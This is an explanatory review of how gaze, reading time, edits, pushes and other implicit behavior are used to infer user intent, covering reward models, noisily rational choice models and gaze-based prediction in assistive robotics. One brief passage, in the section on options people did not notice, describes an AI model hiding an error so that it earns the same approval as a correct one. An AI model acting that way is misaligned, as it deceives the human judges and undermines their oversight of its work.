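# Gaze, hesitation and other implicit behavioral signals as evidence of user intent

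## What implicit signals are and what they might show

People reveal some of what they want without saying it, such as when they look at something, linger, hesitate, fix a mistake or leave. Computers can record much of this behavior. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics and AI training call it implicit feedback, or implicit signals, and use it to infer what a person intends or prefers. Search engines and recommender systems (software that picks the next video or product to show) have relied on it for decades, and developers of robots and AI assistants want to use it too.

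Take a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her word a complaint to her landlord. Two answers appear side by side. She spends most of a minute on the left one and a few seconds on the right, pauses, copies the left one into an email, changes two sentences and closes the window without rating anything. It seems obvious that she preferred the left answer, and perhaps she did. But each thing she did has more than one explanation:

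- She lingered on the left answer. She may have liked it, or it may have been longer or harder to follow, or her phone rang.
- She paused before copying. The two answers may have seemed equally good to her, or her mind was on the landlord.
- She edited the text. Either the answer had something wrong with it, or it was good enough to be worth fixing.
- She left without a word. She had what she came for, or she had given up on getting it.

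According to Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, viewing time can reflect interest, trouble understanding the content or distraction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of the messages people send to chatbots, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. Researchers use the term "confound" for another cause that can produce the same signal, such as a long text producing a long reading time.

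### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

An implicit signal is something a person does involuntarily, or for another purpose, that a system treats as evidence about them. Explicit feedback is a judgment the person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a stated choice. The woman's edit is an implicit signal because she changed the sentences to get a better letter, not to inform the developer.

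Jannach and colleagues describe explicit and implicit signals as a continuum, and note that even a star rating may be mainly a reminder to oneself. People who know that a system reads their actions also start to use those actions to influence it, which Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) call intentional implicit feedback. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, they interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), and often heard of people skipping or clicking posts on purpose to steer what came next. In one of their illustrations, a student tired of a repetitive feed skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping the app will offer something different. A system that treats a fast skip as dislike would misinterpret her. Gaze can become deliberate too. Someone who learns that a robot arm follows her eyes may start to stare at the cup she wants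 as a command, whereas natural gaze is the eye movement people make in the course of a task.

Researchers do not use the terms consistently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer as an implicit signal, though people add a heart to express approval, which makes it explicit feedback in the sense above. Written messages are harder to classify. *Feedback by Design* (2026) separates prompts, which steer a model before it answers, from feedback, which evaluates the answer afterwards, but a follow-up like "no, shorter" both evaluates the last answer and steers the next one.

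### Attention, intent, preference and considered interest

A signal could be evidence of at least four things. Attention is what the person is taking in at the moment. Intent is the goal they are pursuing now, such as picking up the left cup. Preference is how they rank outcomes or answers by how much they want them. Considered interest is what they would endorse on reflection. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, and a signal that is good evidence of attention may be poor evidence of the other three.

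Even attention has to be inferred. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, a 2003 survey by Kelly and Teevan, points out that the time a document is on the screen is not the same as the time someone spends examining it, and that people may examine a document closely without being interested in it.

People sometimes look at an object in order to avoid it, so gaze can show attention without showing an intent to use the object. *Gaze-based intention estimation* (Belardinelli, 2023) reviews research on how the eyes guide the hands, including an experiment in which people picked up a wooden block and carried it past an obstacle to a target. In tasks like this, the eyes run roughly half a second to a second ahead of the hand and go mostly to objects that matter for the task, which makes gaze useful for robots that assist people. Those objects include obstacles, however, so a robot that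 treated every look as a wish to grasp would sometimes reach for something the person was trying to avoid. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, Belardinelli also separates intentions that guide behavior over minutes or longer from those that work over seconds and those that control single movements within fractions of a second. Gaze reveals a good deal about the next step, but systems have had more trouble capturing the larger purpose behind it.

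Jannach and colleagues illustrate the difference between intent and preference with a shopper who is buying for a friend. She intends to buy the item, but the purchase may not be evidence of her own taste.

People sometimes regret choices they made sincerely, so what they prefer in the moment can differ from their considered interest. A man may watch one more video at one in the morning because he wants it more than sleep, then wish the next day that he had gone to bed. The viewing log records only what he wanted that night. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) measured a milder version of this problem in a field experiment with 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomly assigned each user to one of six recommenders, including one that predicted the user's ratings and another that predicted positive actions, such as clicking on a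 film or adding it to a wishlist. Users of the action-based recommender viewed about 73 pages of further recommendations in a month, against 42 for users of the rating-based one. They responded well to front-page recommendations twice as often (15% of page views against 7%), but low ratings and "not interested" clicks were also more common (5% against 2%). Reported satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, and across the site heavier browsing was associated with lower satisfaction. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, since it had only around 60 survey answers per question for each recommender. Satisfaction surveys are also only a rough measure of what people would endorse on reflection.

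### How much a signal should change a belief

Suppose that 10% of the visitors to a shop want a certain item. Of those who want it, 60% look at it for a long time. Another 30% of those who do not want it also look for a long time, because it is odd, brightly colored or next to the door. Among 1,000 visitors, 60 of the 100 who want the item and 270 of the 900 who do not will take a long look. Of these 330 visitors, 60 want the item, or about 18%. A long look therefore nearly doubles the probability that a visitor wants the item, but more than four in five of those who take one do not want it.

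The strength of the evidence lies in the ratio of 60% to 30%, which is 2. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio: how many times more often the signal occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. It multiplies the odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Here the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is again a probability of 18%. A missing signal is also evidence. The absence of a long look has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 70%, or about 0.57, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 6%.

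A signal with a ratio of 1 gives no evidence of intent, however striking it looks. Knowing that almost everyone who wanted the item stared at it is uninformative without knowing how many of the others stared. Confounds weaken a signal by making it more common among those others. If the display is so bright that 60% of the uninterested visitors also look at it, a long look no longer distinguishes them from the interested ones.

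The starting odds matter just as much. With two AI answers side by side and no other information, each has a 50% chance of being the one the person prefers, and a signal with a ratio of 2 raises that to 67%. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8, which raises the shop visitor's probability from 10% to 47%. But signals from one person are seldom independent. A long look, slow scrolling and a late click may all happen because the text is long, in which case the second and third signals add very little to the first.

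Kelly and Teevan give the usual argument for weak signals, which is that they are generally less accurate than ratings but require no extra effort from the user and come in large quantities. A large quantity of data reduces random error but doesn't correct for a confound, which pushes the observations in the same direction every time.

### Why developers want the signals

Few people rate AI answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) report that 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That figure is poorly sourced, because they cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appears to take it from a 2024 guide on a software company's blog. But direct counts are about as low. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 software developers using Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks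 and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of an AI reviewer of research papers voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments (2.5%). Han and colleagues report hearts on roughly 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages. These rates are not strictly comparable because they count different things (people, turns, comments).

The people who do leave ratings are also unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the assistant Claude, warns that these users choose whether to rate, so their ratings may over-represent conversations that went very well or very badly.

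Implicit signals are more plentiful than explicit ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages. It labeled about 8% of turns as positive or negative, more than 13 times the share with a rating. In a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases.

Researchers commonly argue that asking users for feedback more often would annoy them. This is plausible, but it has less experimental support than the citations suggest. Nam and colleagues say ratings are scarce because users are unwilling to interrupt their work, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, likewise say that requests for feedback can be disruptive. Chang and colleagues cite the MovieLens experiment by Zhao and colleagues for the claim that frequent requests lower satisfaction, but that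 experiment compared recommendation algorithms and did not vary how often users were asked.

Clarifying questions can make users more satisfied. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 participants everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and for half of them the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. Those participants were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers in which the researchers had planted a violation of a stated requirement. Perhaps people mind a question less when they expect it to improve the answer than when it only serves the developer's records. A short reading time doesn't necessarily show dislike, since the group that spent less time reviewing the answers was also more satisfied.

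### How a reward model turns judgments into training

Developers commonly put human judgments to use through a reward model, a model trained to predict how much people would approve of an output. In the usual procedure, annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

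P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest probability it can to the choices the annotators made. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

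Han and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness in this way and another on hearts. For the second, they marked each of a million answers 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not, then trained the model to estimate the probability of a heart. Implicit signals can likewise replace the annotator's choice, or they can serve as extra input, as when Chang and colleagues predicted preferences from gaze and mouse movement.

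A reward model predicts whatever its labels record. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI, and users often leave one as a warm goodbye. Han and colleagues caution that a model trained on hearts mostly captures positive tone, which is different from the quality of the answer.

### From newsgroups to assistants

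*Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* traces the use of implicit evidence to InfoScope, a program that Stevens described in 1993. InfoScope filtered messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups with far more messages than anyone could read. It recorded whether a user read or ignored a message, whether they saved or deleted it, and whether they posted a reply. Stevens found such evidence good for tracking long-term interests because it accumulates constantly without interrupting the user.

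A year later Morita and Shinoda added reading time. As Kelly and Teevan recount, eight people read and rated some 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks and spent longer on the ones they found interesting. The best cutoff was 20 seconds. Of the articles people read for longer than that, 70% were interesting, but these made up only 30% of all the interesting articles. Much of the later research kept to reading time and document selection, partly because, as Kelly and Teevan observe, these are easy to record.

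Implicit signals became commercially successful with the web. Google's PageRank treated a link as an endorsement, although the person who added it had usually just been writing a page. Search engines later trained their rankings on clicks. Recommender systems relied for a time on explicit feedback. The Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006, rewarded accurate prediction of star ratings. By 2012, according to Zhao and colleagues, Netflix's engineers were arguing that ratings were only part of what mattered, because members want to watch many films they would not rate highly.

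Clicks, the most useful implicit signal of the web era, are largely missing from chat assistants. Chang and colleagues note that people seldom click on links in an assistant's answer, and that when they do, it is unclear what the click means. The remaining signals are mouse movements, gaze, edits and the wording of the user's next message. Early results from using that wording are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on what users say in their reactions, rather than only on whether they were pleased or displeased, improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

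## Reading behavior as a choice

In the shop example, the likelihood ratio came from counting how many visitors take a long look. Often nobody has such counts. When someone pushes a robot arm away for the first time, there is no record of how often people push when they mind the arm's path and when they don't. Researchers use a model of choice instead. They assume that the person picked from a set of options and that people pick better options more often, then work backward from the pick to what the person wants.

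In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observed that research on demonstrations, corrections, off switches and several other kinds of behavior could be written as versions of this model, and they gave the model a general form.

### The model

The model has five parts:

- C, the choice set, contains the options the system assumes the person could have taken. A single option is c.
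- ξ is a trajectory, meaning a course of events. For a robot, it is the sequence of positions and movements from start to finish.
- ψ, the grounding, links each option to the trajectory it implies.
- r, the reward function, gives each trajectory a number for how much the person wants it. This is the unknown.
- β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

The probability that the person picks option c is then

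P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where exp(x) means e^x and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. With two options and β = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section.

Researchers call this behavior noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at large β they pick the best option almost every time. Only the product of β and the reward matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

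Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that a person settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by some amount ε. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the exponential one is the most spread out (it has the highest entropy), so it adds no further assumptions. A smaller ε corresponds to a larger β. This argument makes the formula a reasonable default for a researcher who knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

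Different kinds of behavior differ only in their choice sets and groundings:

| Behavior | Assumed options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction by a push | Every way of displacing the arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
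| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the whole planned path |

The off switch shows why the grounding is useful. A reward function over trajectories can't score a button press directly, but it can score stopping here and carrying on. A person who presses the button preferred stopping, which is evidence that something bad lay ahead, and a robot can use that evidence the next time it plans a route. The framework is still used, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which models demonstrations and the off switch this way.

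### A push on a robot arm

A robot arm passes close to a woman working at a table. She either minds its path or doesn't, and the odds are even. She can push the arm or leave it alone. If she minds, a push is worth +1 to her after subtracting the effort. If she doesn't mind, it is worth −1. Leaving the arm alone is worth 0. With β = 1:

P(push | she minds) = e^1 / (e^1 + e^0) = 73%

P(push | she does not mind) = e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^0) = 27%

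The likelihood ratio is 2.7, so a push raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 73%. With β = 3, the two figures are 95% and 5% and the ratio is 20, so the same push raises the probability to 95%. Changing β alone therefore turns the push from weak evidence into near proof.

The model also treats leaving the arm alone as a choice. That choice lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to 27% with β = 1, and to 5% with β = 3. But if she was reading and never saw the arm, she would have left it alone whether she minded or not, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. The model lowers it anyway, and after three passes that she didn't see, the probability is below 5% even with the lower value, β = 1.

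Adding the chance that she noticed the arm corrects the model. If there was a 50% chance that she noticed it, then with β = 3 her inaction lowers the probability to 35% instead of 5%. This requires an estimate of what she noticed, which the original model doesn't provide. Eye tracking might help, since it can at least show whether she looked toward the arm.

### Options the person did not have

A man uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are difficult, and his best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use this case to show how an overly large choice set can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what he intended. If the set contains every possible movement, he appears to have passed over many that spill less, and the formula implies that he wanted to spill. If it contains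 only his own movement and clumsier versions of it, his attempt is the most upright option, and the formula implies that he wanted the cup level.

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that a robot err toward assuming the person had too few options rather than too many. They prove that if the person always picks the best available option, a robot that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. They also had ten students teach a robot arm three tasks. Their method, which compared each demonstration with similar and simpler ones, recovered the students' goals more accurately than a method that assumed the students could demonstrate anything. Because they designed every task so that the students could not show what they wanted, the result may not apply to skilled users with good controls.

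Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, recommend the opposite, a large choice set, because it is less likely to leave out real options. They simulated people crossing small grid worlds that contained lava, gave the robot various wrong choice sets, and measured regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good route. Mean regret was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's real options plus a better one the person lacked. When the set also left out some real options, the mean was 2.06. One extreme case out of 24 accounts for about half of that figure, but the mechanism is clear. The person's choice can be the worst item in the robot's set, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth.

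The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The guarantee for small sets holds only if everything in the set was available to the person, and the worst results in the simulations came from sets that included imaginary options and omitted real ones. The designer's choice of which options to include matters most. For someone who watches a video to the end, a sensible choice set might be the few videos on the screen and the option of leaving, rather than the whole catalog.

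### Options the person did not notice or misjudged

People don't always know about every option available to them. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The same problem arises when people judge the work of AI systems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) contrasts a "naive" learner, which assumes the human judge saw everything that happened, with one that models what the judge could see. An assistant that hides an error may earn the same approval as one that made no error, and a naive learner can't distinguish between the two.

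People also make choices based on false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, so she prefers a path that goes left. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she values something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose splitting her evaluation of a path into the reward along the way and her estimate of what will follow. They prove that under certain conditions this recovers her goal even when the estimate is wrong, and their simulations support this. Telling the two parts apart requires more choices than a single glance or push provides.

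### Other reasons for acting

The woman at the table might push the arm by accident while reaching for her phone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this whether or not she minds the arm's path. With β = 3, a push now raises the probability that she minds to 87% instead of 95%. Rare accidents lower the probability this much because the 95% figure depended on a push being very unlikely if she doesn't mind.

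People also act to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. Someone may order an unfamiliar dish out of curiosity, and their early choices are weaker evidence of taste than later ones. Others act to influence the system, like the student in the previous section who skipped videos she normally enjoys.

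Involuntary signals fit the model least well. A push is plausibly a choice, but few people decide whether to pause before answering. Jeon and colleagues expect their formula to apply to many types of feedback, but not all. The natural way to handle a pause is to model the decision the person was making and treat the pause as a by-product, which requires a separate account of how the decision and the pause are related.

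### Mistakes of the wrong kind

Under noisy rationality, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and β describes how much less often. Much of the earlier work set β to 1 or another constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a single mistake can nearly rule out that goal. If β is too low, the robot mostly remains less certain than it could be. They advise guessing low when in doubt.

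It is better to measure β separately for each kind of behavior. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. In a study with seven participants, using the measured values improved learning from demonstrations, which people gave through deliberately slippery controls. Using the measured values made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. But a developer can't easily assign a goal to someone who is browsing or cooking, and a β measured on comparisons may not apply to glances.

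No value of β will fix a systematic bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β helped with short-sighted people but not with over-optimistic ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks toward the only prize in view, unaware of a bigger one farther off. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two prizes are worth nearly the same. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of people's irrationality impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did.

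The formula also mishandles options that resemble each other. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) showed 40 people a map with two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another 37 people saw the same map with two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first. Because the formula counts every route separately, it predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but the actual share was 41%. The paper's alternative gives less weight to options that have close neighbors. It predicted 47.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from 41%. Product pages and video feeds contain many near-duplicates, so a system that uses the standard formula there would infer too strong a preference when someone chooses the odd one out.

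Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. But they also prove that the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if, roughly, making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined toward it. Simple exceptions to this condition exist, but in their tests with simulated and real people, small modeling errors did not lead to large errors in the reward.

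*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a fixed β by varying it from one judgment to the next. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β where a bias seems likely. Models trained this way on data in which biased answers won three times as often as correct ones favored biased answers less than models trained in the usual way. The preferences were simulated from questions with known right answers. Matters of taste have no right answer to check against, and a language model might discount a sincere but unusual preference as a bias.

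### Combining signals

When signals are independent given the person's goal, Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Each signal has its own choice set, grounding and β. The calculation is easiest with odds. Suppose two cups on a table are equally likely at first, a person's gaze alone would make the left cup 80% likely, and their joystick movement alone would make it 60% likely. The odds for the left cup are 4:1 and 3:2, which multiply to 6:1, or about 86%.

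The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer if it counts one glance twice, say as "looked at the left cup first" and "looked at the left cup longest". The odds become 4 × 4 = 16:1, a probability of 94%, although there was only one glance. Adding sensors or features can therefore make a system more confident without making it more accurate.

Signals can also depend on each other because the person chooses which one to give. Someone who switches a robot off, when they could have pushed it onto a better path, reveals that they saw no good correction. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a grid world with lava. A robot that considered the unused option learned more from the same action than one that ignored it, as long as the simulated person had weighed both options. If the person chose at random between switching the robot off and pushing it, assuming the choice was deliberate made the robot's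 conclusions worse.

### When to act and when to ask

Even with an accurate probability of what the user wants, a system needs a rule for deciding whether to act. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed comparing the expected value of acting, doing nothing and asking the user. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from the text of an email whether the reader wanted to schedule something. The program did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. The thresholds between these responses depend on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. An unwanted window is worse for someone absorbed in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. The threshold can be lower on a large screen, where the window is less of a nuisance.

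Suppose a robot must fetch one of two cups. The right cup is worth 1, the wrong one costs 4, and asking costs 0.2 but always reveals the right cup. If p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right:

value of acting = p − 4(1 − p)

value of asking = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Acting is better only when p is above 96%. If the penalty for the wrong cup is only 0.25, the threshold falls to 84%. At that threshold, the robot should ask when p is 80%, but counting the glance twice falsely raises p to 94%, so it acts.

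The answer changes again if the person can redirect the arm after a wrong reach and still get the right cup, with a total penalty of 0.25. Acting is then worth 1 − 0.25(1 − p), which is more than the 0.8 for asking whenever p exceeds 20%. Since the likelier of two cups always has a probability of at least 50%, the robot should never ask.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses language models to make this comparison. It lists possible intentions, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and asks only if asking has the higher net expected value. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering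 task, it often found no benefit in asking first when users could correct its answers afterward. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results depend on how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

Many assistants use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a hand-tuned threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) argues that such thresholds transfer poorly to new tasks and new costs, as one would expect from the arithmetic above. Without a rule of this kind, language models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which ten models consistently asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem worsened as conversations went on. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer.

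## Gaze and what a person is about to do

People usually look at a cup before they reach for it. A robot that detects the look could start to help before the person has touched a control or spoken. But people also look at many things they do not want, and they sometimes pick things up without looking.

### From pictures of the eye to fixations

Most eye trackers film the eye while shining infrared light on it, which people can't see. The light makes a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the picture much more than the reflection does, so the gap between the two shows which way the eye is pointing. To calibrate the tracker, the person looks at a few known points, and the software uses them to map that person's eye positions to places in the scene.

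The tracker then produces a stream of gaze points, often 30 to 90 a second. Software divides the stream into fixations, short periods when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. A simple rule is to record a fixation whenever the gaze points stay within a small area for a minimum time. Finally, the software assigns each fixation to an object, usually the nearest one. If the tracker is built into glasses, the software must also work out where the wearer's head is, and researchers often put printed markers on the table to make this easier.

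Good eye-tracking glasses have an error of about half a degree. What that means in practice depends on the distance:

error at the object = distance × tan(angular error)

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, calculated that eye-tracking glasses accurate to 0.6 degrees would be off by just over 9 mm at 89 cm, the reach of their robot arm. That hardly matters for a bottle, but it is about the width of a fork handle.

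Ordinary cameras are much less precise. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky, 2026) estimated gaze from a Pepper robot's built-in camera, using software with an average error of about 10 degrees, or 18 cm at a distance of one meter. That was precise enough for the study's purpose of distinguishing looks at the robot's face from looks at its tablet, but it could not distinguish looks at two cups standing side by side.

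### Why the eyes arrive first

The eyes see fine detail only near the center of gaze. To pick up a cup, a person needs to know exactly where the handle is, so they look at it before reaching for it. Belardinelli adds that signals take time to travel from the senses to the muscles, so the brain has to plan a movement from information it already has. The eyes collect that information in advance and then monitor the movement.

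*Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) reports that in an earlier study of people making sandwiches, 87% of reaches came with a fixation on the target. To predict a reach from gaze, a robot needs the reverse figure, the share of fixations that lead to a reach, which is probably much lower.

The link between looking and reaching is weaker when someone operates a robot arm. Unlike with their own hand, they can't feel where the gripper is, so they spend much of their time watching the robot instead of the object they want.

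### The Midas touch problem

Around 1990 the computer scientist Robert Jacob named a problem with controlling computers by eye after King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold, even his food. If a computer treats every look as a command, people will give commands without meaning to. They can keep their hands off a mouse while they decide what to do, but they can't stop looking at things. Even a steady look may not reflect what the person has in mind. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier interview study who was looking at the interviewer while focusing on a bottle behind them.

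The usual fixes require something in addition to the look:

- A dwell threshold. The system acts only if the gaze stays on the object for a set time, such as half a second.
- A blink. This works without hands, but the system has to distinguish deliberate blinks from ordinary ones.
- A pinch. On Apple's Vision Pro headset, the user looks at a button and taps thumb and finger together. People who can't move their hands can't use this method.

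A dwell threshold is hard to set because a short one lets ordinary looks trigger actions, while a long one slows the system and misses real selections. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues recorded 24 non-disabled people who selected objects by looking at them while an experimenter secretly operated the robot. Participants were told to keep looking at the object they had chosen, but a threshold of 500 milliseconds would still have registered only about 70% of their selections, with rates ranging from 92% for a cup to 38% for a piece of food. The food lay closest to the participants, who tended to look down at it without lowering their heads, and the eye-tracking glasses were less accurate at that angle.

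Another solution is to limit which looks can trigger an action. The same group's *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes a system for people with severe physical disabilities that uses small pictures attached to objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The user can look at the rest of the cup freely, and the robot starts only when their gaze rests on the symbol. The system identified the right object and task in up to 97.9% of measurements.

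All of these methods turn gaze into a deliberate command, which makes it useful as a control but no longer an implicit signal. The alternative is to let people look around normally, predict what they want from the pattern of their gaze, and make sure a wrong prediction does little harm.

### Predicting a request before the person speaks

*Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015) studied 13 pairs of people seated at a table with 23 toy sandwich ingredients. One person played a customer and asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing, and the other put them on the bread. Then they swapped roles. Both wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers left out requests with too much missing gaze data and analyzed the remaining 276.

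The simplest method was to guess the ingredient the customer had looked at last, which was correct 65% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct 4–11% of the time, depending on how many ingredients were left. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on four facts about each ingredient: how many times the customer had glanced at it, how long the first glance lasted, how long they looked at it in total and whether they looked at it last. The classifier was correct 76% of the time. Total looking time was the most informative of the four.

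Correct predictions came an average of 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke, but a robot could not safely use all of that time. The researchers measured it from the last change in the prediction, which a robot can identify only in hindsight. When the prediction last changed, the classifier gave the correct ingredient an average probability of only 36%, which rose to 75% by the time the customer spoke. A stricter version, which made a prediction only when an ingredient reached 50%, answered 71% of requests and was right on 86% of those.

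In 23 of 62 wrong predictions, the glasses had recorded no look at the ingredient before the customer asked for it. The customer may have chosen it during the previous request, or the glasses may have missed the look. In other cases, customers divided their attention between two or more ingredients, or looked longer at one they then rejected. Customers also sometimes glanced from an ingredient to the worker and back, apparently to draw the worker's attention to it, so the 76% does not come from implicit signals alone.

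Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that acted on predictions made from a person's gaze. Twenty-four participants ordered fruit for smoothies from a menu of 12. The robot planned a movement when the probability that the person wanted a particular fruit passed 36% and began to move at 43%, going farther when the prediction was more certain. It grasped the fruit only after the person asked for it aloud.

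The predictions were correct for only 56% of requests, partly because the gaze tracking was imprecise. In a check beforehand, participants looked at fruits and named them, and the system identified 81% correctly and mostly confused the rest with a neighboring fruit. In 26 of the 53 wrong predictions, the system also had no record of the person looking at the fruit they then requested.

The robot still grasped the fruit sooner when it moved before the request, taking 6.3 seconds after the request on average, compared with 8.8 seconds when it waited. Even after a wrong prediction it took only 7.4 seconds, because about half of the wrong predictions were for a fruit next to the right one and the arm was already close. Wrong predictions added so little time that it made sense to act at a probability of 43%.

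Eight participants said they preferred the robot that moved early, and two preferred the one that waited. One of those two found it "freaky" that the early-moving robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other had seen it move in the wrong direction.

### Two cups and a joystick

In the smoothie experiment, the spoken request corrected every wrong prediction, but someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick makes no such request. In shared control, the software infers which object the person is steering toward and adds its own movement to theirs. Aronson and Admoni investigated when gaze would improve this inference.

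They first showed that the joystick is often enough. If two cups are both straight ahead, pushing forward does not reveal which one the user wants, but the robot has no need to know, because forward is the right direction for both. Once the paths separate, the user steers toward one cup and reveals the goal just when the robot needs it. Aronson and Admoni prove a version of this for users who follow the noisily rational model of the previous section with β = 1. Once mistakes are costly enough, the expected loss from the robot's choice of movement is at most

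R_max / (1 + e^(R_min) / (n − 1))

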